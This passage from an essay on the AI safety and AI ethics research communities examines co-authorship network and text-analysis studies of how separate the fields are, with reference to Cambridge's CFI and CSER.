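To find the relevant papers, they took keywords from surveys of each field. The safety list has 114 terms, including "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "existential risk". The ethics list has 102, including "algorithmic bias", "predictive policing" and "human dignity". Cave co-wrote one of the surveys they used for the ethics list.

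Keywords alone matched many irrelevant papers. In a trial, the list of ethics keywords matched 80% of papers about AI ethics, but also 56% of papers on unrelated subjects. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and discard papers that weren't mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. On a sample of 120 decisions, the model agreed with each of two human judges more than 90% of the time.

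They labelled each paper by its keywords. A paper with terms from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and a paper with terms from both counted as mixed, even if it had nine safety terms and one ethics term. By this rule, about 45% of the papers were safety, 46% ethics and under 10% mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, using the keywords from all of that author's papers together.

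A co-authorship network has a point for each author and a link between any two who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. Of these, 27% were pure safety authors, 22% pure ethics authors and 51% mixed.

Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join people in the same field. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethicists. The overall figure is higher than the other two because a link between the fields is counted in both fields' percentages but only once in the total. In a network of 100 links with these percentages, about 47 would join two safety researchers, 36 would join two ethicists and 17 would join one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would have been between the fields.

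These figures leave no share for links to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left mixed authors out of this calculation or to have assigned each of them to the nearer side. If they left them out, the 83% describes only the half of authors whose papers all used one vocabulary, and the best-known measure of the divide omits the people most likely to work across it.

### Why a few people can hold two groups together

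In a hypothetical group of eight researchers, A, B, C and D work on safety, and W, X, Y and Z work on ethics. Within each field, every pair has written a paper together, except A and C in safety and Y and Z in ethics. D has also written with W and with X.

That makes 12 links, of which 10 (83%) are within a field, the same share as in the real network. If A wants an introduction to Y, the shortest route is through D and then W. Every route from A, B or C to an ethicist goes through D. If D takes another job, only one of the eight people has left, but the remaining safety researchers lose all connection with the ethicists.

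Now suppose D has written with W but not X, and A has written with Z instead. There are still 12 links, 10 of them within a field. But if D leaves, A can introduce everyone.

| | D wrote with both W and X | D wrote with W, and A with Z |
|---|---|---|
| Links within a field | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Cross-field pairs still connected after D leaves | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Homophily is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much a connection depends on one person. Roytburg and Miller therefore also counted the shortest routes between safety researchers and ethicists. They found that the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of these routes. The top 5% lay on 88%. (Their abstract credits more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but Roytburg and Miller label the table with these results as a count of authors.)

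When they then removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8%, and with 400 removed it reached 90.7%. Removing those 400, about 9% of all the authors, cut the share of links that crossed between the fields from 17% to 9%. Prolific authors were evidently more likely than others to write with people in the other field.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the routes between safety and ethics depend on a few people, but little of this dependence is peculiar to those two fields. In any science, people with many co-authors lie on many of the routes between other people. If someone shuffled the labels of the eight imaginary researchers, D would still lie on many routes between "safety" and "ethics", because D has the most co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels in the real network, the top 5% of authors still lay on 86.4% of the routes, only slightly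 less than the 88.1% with the real labels. Removing 100 authors cut the top 1%'s share of routes to zero, which Roytburg and Miller treat as a sign of extreme fragility, but it did the same with shuffled labels.

Their figures for distance are mixed too. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethicist were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But the figure for pairs of ethicists was even lower, at 15.0%. Ethicists are apparently so scattered that they are often as far from one another as from safety researchers. The study's best evidence of a divide is therefore that people mostly write with others in their own field.

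Cambridge resembles the first arrangement in the table, since all its joint papers depended on Cave or Weller. This dependence is heavier than in the wider network, though two people can more easily dominate a list of six papers than a network of thousands of authors.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. Homophily was lower there, at 71.2%. They attribute this to people who write one paper with each side, which links the two papers even though the two sets of co-authors never meet. Whittlestone's papers at Cambridge would form links of this kind.

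### What the network leaves out

All six joint Cambridge papers are journal articles or reports, and Roytburg and Miller included neither type. They had good reasons to use conference proceedings, which are easy to collect in full and are where most technical researchers publish. But a philosopher who writes for journals, or a literary scholar who edits books, may not appear in the network. Someone who published at AIES once would also be left out, because authors needed two papers to be included.

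Like the count of Cambridge papers, the network leaves out the influence of people who read and cite each other without writing together. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this and say they measured social and institutional separation rather than a complete lack of shared ideas.

The share of joint papers on AI:FAR's list, six out of a little over a hundred, is not directly comparable with the 9.5% of papers that Roytburg and Miller called mixed, because they classified papers by the words used rather than by who wrote them. One safety researcher working alone could write a mixed paper by mentioning both jailbreaking and racism.

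Nobody seems to have made the count needed to compare Cambridge fairly with the wider field. It would require a full list of publications by CFI and CSER staff, each author's field and a count of every pair who had written together. It would also have to allow for the size of each group. For example, a centre with nine ethicists and three safety researchers would have 66 possible pairs, of which 27, or 41%, would cross between the fields. If only 17% of the pairs who had written together crossed between the fields, the centre would be just slightly less divided than the wider field, even though everyone worked in the same place.

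### Do the two sides discuss each other?

Researchers can take each other seriously without writing together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh look for evidence of this in the text of papers.

The study's ethics sample is about 1,770 papers from every year of AIES and FAccT. Safety has no equivalent pair of conferences, so the safety sample combines an earlier collection with papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers, for a total of about 1,780. The organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic and CSER, but not CFI, so most of CFI's work on stories, gender and race is missing from this study too. CSER's papers count as AI safety.

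Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety often study the same fault for different reasons. Suppose a hospital buys a system that another hospital trained on its own patients. A safety researcher may measure how much accuracy the system loses there, while an ethicist may ask whether it loses more for some groups of patients than for others. Both fields also study how to learn what people value and build it into AI systems, how to prevent deliberate misuse, and how to audit systems. Some methods belong almost entirely to one field, such as designing systems together with the people they will affect, in ethics, and imagining the world after artificial general intelligence, in safety.

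Even when the two sides shared a problem, they often didn't discuss it with each other. Of the ethics papers, 75% never mentioned AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned AI ethics. Most papers that did mention the other field did so only in passing.

To classify the papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model give each one two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the authors address the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far they combine the concerns of both fields. Combinations of high and low scores give four modes. The last column of the table applies the description of each mode to a research centre.

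| Mode | In a paper | Evidence at a research centre |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | The authors attack the other field's position and adopt none of its concerns | Members publicly question one another's motives or legitimacy |
| Disengagement | The authors leave the other field's position out | Members avoid the dispute or dismiss it as a clash of personalities |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | The authors combine concerns or methods from both fields but don't discuss how the fields disagree | The groups share a name, events or courses, but run separate programmes and avoid hard questions about each other's work |
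| Critical bridging | The authors discuss the disagreement and offer something both fields can use | The groups hold debates on the record, choose research problems together, and write standards or proposals that both will defend |

By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, while 72 showed compartmentalised coexistence, 59 critical bridging and 32 radical confrontation. Confrontational papers were a tiny share of both fields, but ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), which fits Häggström's impression that most of the hostility comes from ethicists. People who know the dispute from newspapers and social media might expect a lot more confrontation in the research.

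The exact numbers deserve some caution. The researchers checked the model's scores on 272 papers and at first agreed with it only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure isn't an independent check. A disengaged paper also isn't necessarily a sign of a problem, since someone writing about a faster way to detect corrupted data has no particular reason to discuss racial justice.

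The few papers that engaged with the other field were mostly about values and governance. About 30% of these bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning or with how to find out what people value, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, compared with about 20% of disengaged papers. A centre of philosophers and policy researchers, like CFI, should therefore find bridging easier than an engineering department would.

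### Separate compartments or a bridge?

Compartmentalised coexistence can look a lot like critical bridging from outside, because in both cases the groups attend the same events, speak well of each other and appear on the same website. The difference shows when they disagree. In compartmentalised coexistence, each group states its priorities unchallenged, or they divide the work so that one handles fairness and the other alignment. Groups engaged in critical bridging identify the disagreement, decide which parts they can settle, and work together on those without pretending to agree on the rest.

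Suppose a centre holds a conference on AI in policing. If the ethicists speak in the morning about wrongful arrests and the safety researchers speak in the afternoon about unreliable models, the two groups are coexisting. The centre would come closer to bridging them if it asked both groups whether the police should have a facial recognition system that worked perfectly, published their answers, and had them draft a joint test for any system the police might buy. The ethicists might still want a ban. If the safety researchers disagreed, a record of their reasons would help anyone deciding whether to impose one.

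Roytburg and Miller presented their study in 2026 at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to unite the two fields. They praised the association but pointed out that its call for papers still tended to put the subjects in separate tracks.

Separation isn't always a failure, though. Bristow and colleagues recommend "holistic institutions", in which different teams take responsibility for different concerns. A government, for example, could have one department deal with discrimination and another with catastrophic risk, so that neither has to prove its concern matters more. CFI's separate programmes fit this advice fairly well. They let people with different priorities get on with their work, and one side can attract attention without the other losing jobs.

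The drawback of coexistence is that some problems belong to neither team. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language in AI systems have biased the systems against marginalised groups. If one team builds the filter and another studies discrimination in hiring, each may assume that checking the filter for bias is someone else's job. Coexistence also makes it easy for one field to rediscover what the other already knows, or to mention the other's concerns to deflect criticism without changing its own work.

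On the evidence so far, the two sides at Cambridge have mostly coexisted without working together. CFI and CSER share an institute and a programme, but most research and advice to government has come from one side or the other. Even Price and Cave do not seem to have debated their disagreement about intelligence in print.

Cambridge has also done some bridging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite two of the 2019 to 2021 papers about the divide as examples of critical bridging, one by Prunkl and Whittlestone and one by Stix and Maas. Each had an author at Cambridge. McInerney's article on arms-race rhetoric also fits their description, since she accepted an argument from the safety side and explained what it had missed. Bridging papers make up under 2% of the whole collection, so this is a good record for two small centres. But most of it is writing by a few people, and much of that is about the need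 for bridging. The public record contains no evaluation standard that CFI's justice researchers and CSER's risk researchers designed together.

The separation is probably smaller at Cambridge than in the field as a whole, in that researchers on the two sides are more likely to know and discuss each other's arguments. It is much less clear that they are more likely to write papers together. Any shortage of joint papers may have less to do with attitudes than with the number of people available, since AI:FAR has had few full-time researchers.

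Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the most promising subject for more bridging is what tests of AI systems can establish. Among the 163 papers that weren't disengaged, they found this theme in about three-quarters of those from each field. Ethicists complained that many benchmarks don't define what they measure, and safety researchers complained that a method for detecting whether a model believes a sentence may instead detect whether the sentence contains a "not". CFI already has a programme on this problem, so it would only need to bring in its ethicists.

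### Are there only two camps?

All of these comparisons assume that researchers belong to one side or the other. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, call this a false binary. They accept that the two communities exist, but say the communities overlap and that a simple division is a poor model of what people think.

In the full version of their paper, Bristow and colleagues list many questions on which people disagree, such as whether intelligence can be measured as a quantity, whether the concentration of power in AI companies threatens democracy, whether it will be dangerous to let anyone download powerful models, and whether developers can choose where the technology goes or competition will decide for them. They accept that the answers may correlate with membership of a camp, but they think many people hold combinations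 that fit neither stereotype. CFI's researchers, for example, have treated intelligence as the source of human power, as a set of separate abilities to measure, and as an idea with a long history of justifying oppression, and these positions don't divide neatly into safety and ethics.

The debate also includes accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and regard both ethicists and safety researchers as obstacles. Security professionals, open-source developers, investors and people in poorer countries have their own concerns. On both the political left and right, some people fear uncontrollable AI and others dismiss the idea.

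Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp story could do harm even if it is inaccurate. They draw on research into "ideological sorting", in which people's opinions line up into two exclusive groups. Sorting makes conflicts more likely to escalate because it leaves fewer people who agree with each group about some things and can explain each group to the other. If newcomers hear that they must pick a side, fewer people will hold such mixed views, and the story will become more accurate.

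The network study is the strongest reply to the idea that the two camps are only a stereotype. Only 17% of the co-author links crossed between the fields, when about half would have done so by chance. Even a young ethicist with moderate views about extinction will probably meet, hire and write with mostly other ethicists.

But Roytburg and Miller couldn't have discovered a third camp, because they started with two lists of keywords and placed everyone on a line between them. Even on that line, just over half of the people with two or more papers fell in the middle. Their data show that the two ends are far apart, but not that most researchers are at one end or the other. A better test would first look for clusters using only the links, without the labels, and then check how many there were and what their members studied.

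The two studies don't even divide subjects between ethics and safety in the same way. Roytburg and Miller told their language model to count the moral status of AI as ethics, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list AI consciousness and welfare among the concerns of safety. Lucius Caviola's work on digital minds is therefore ethics under the first rule and safety under the second. The problem is bigger for AI governance, which is AI:FAR's main work. "AI governance" is on Roytburg and Miller's list of ethics keywords, so they would classify a CSER paper on the subject as pure ethics if it used none of their safety terms. If an ethicist from CFI had co-written it, Roytburg and Miller would treat the co-authors as colleagues from the same field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count the same paper as AI safety because it came from CSER.
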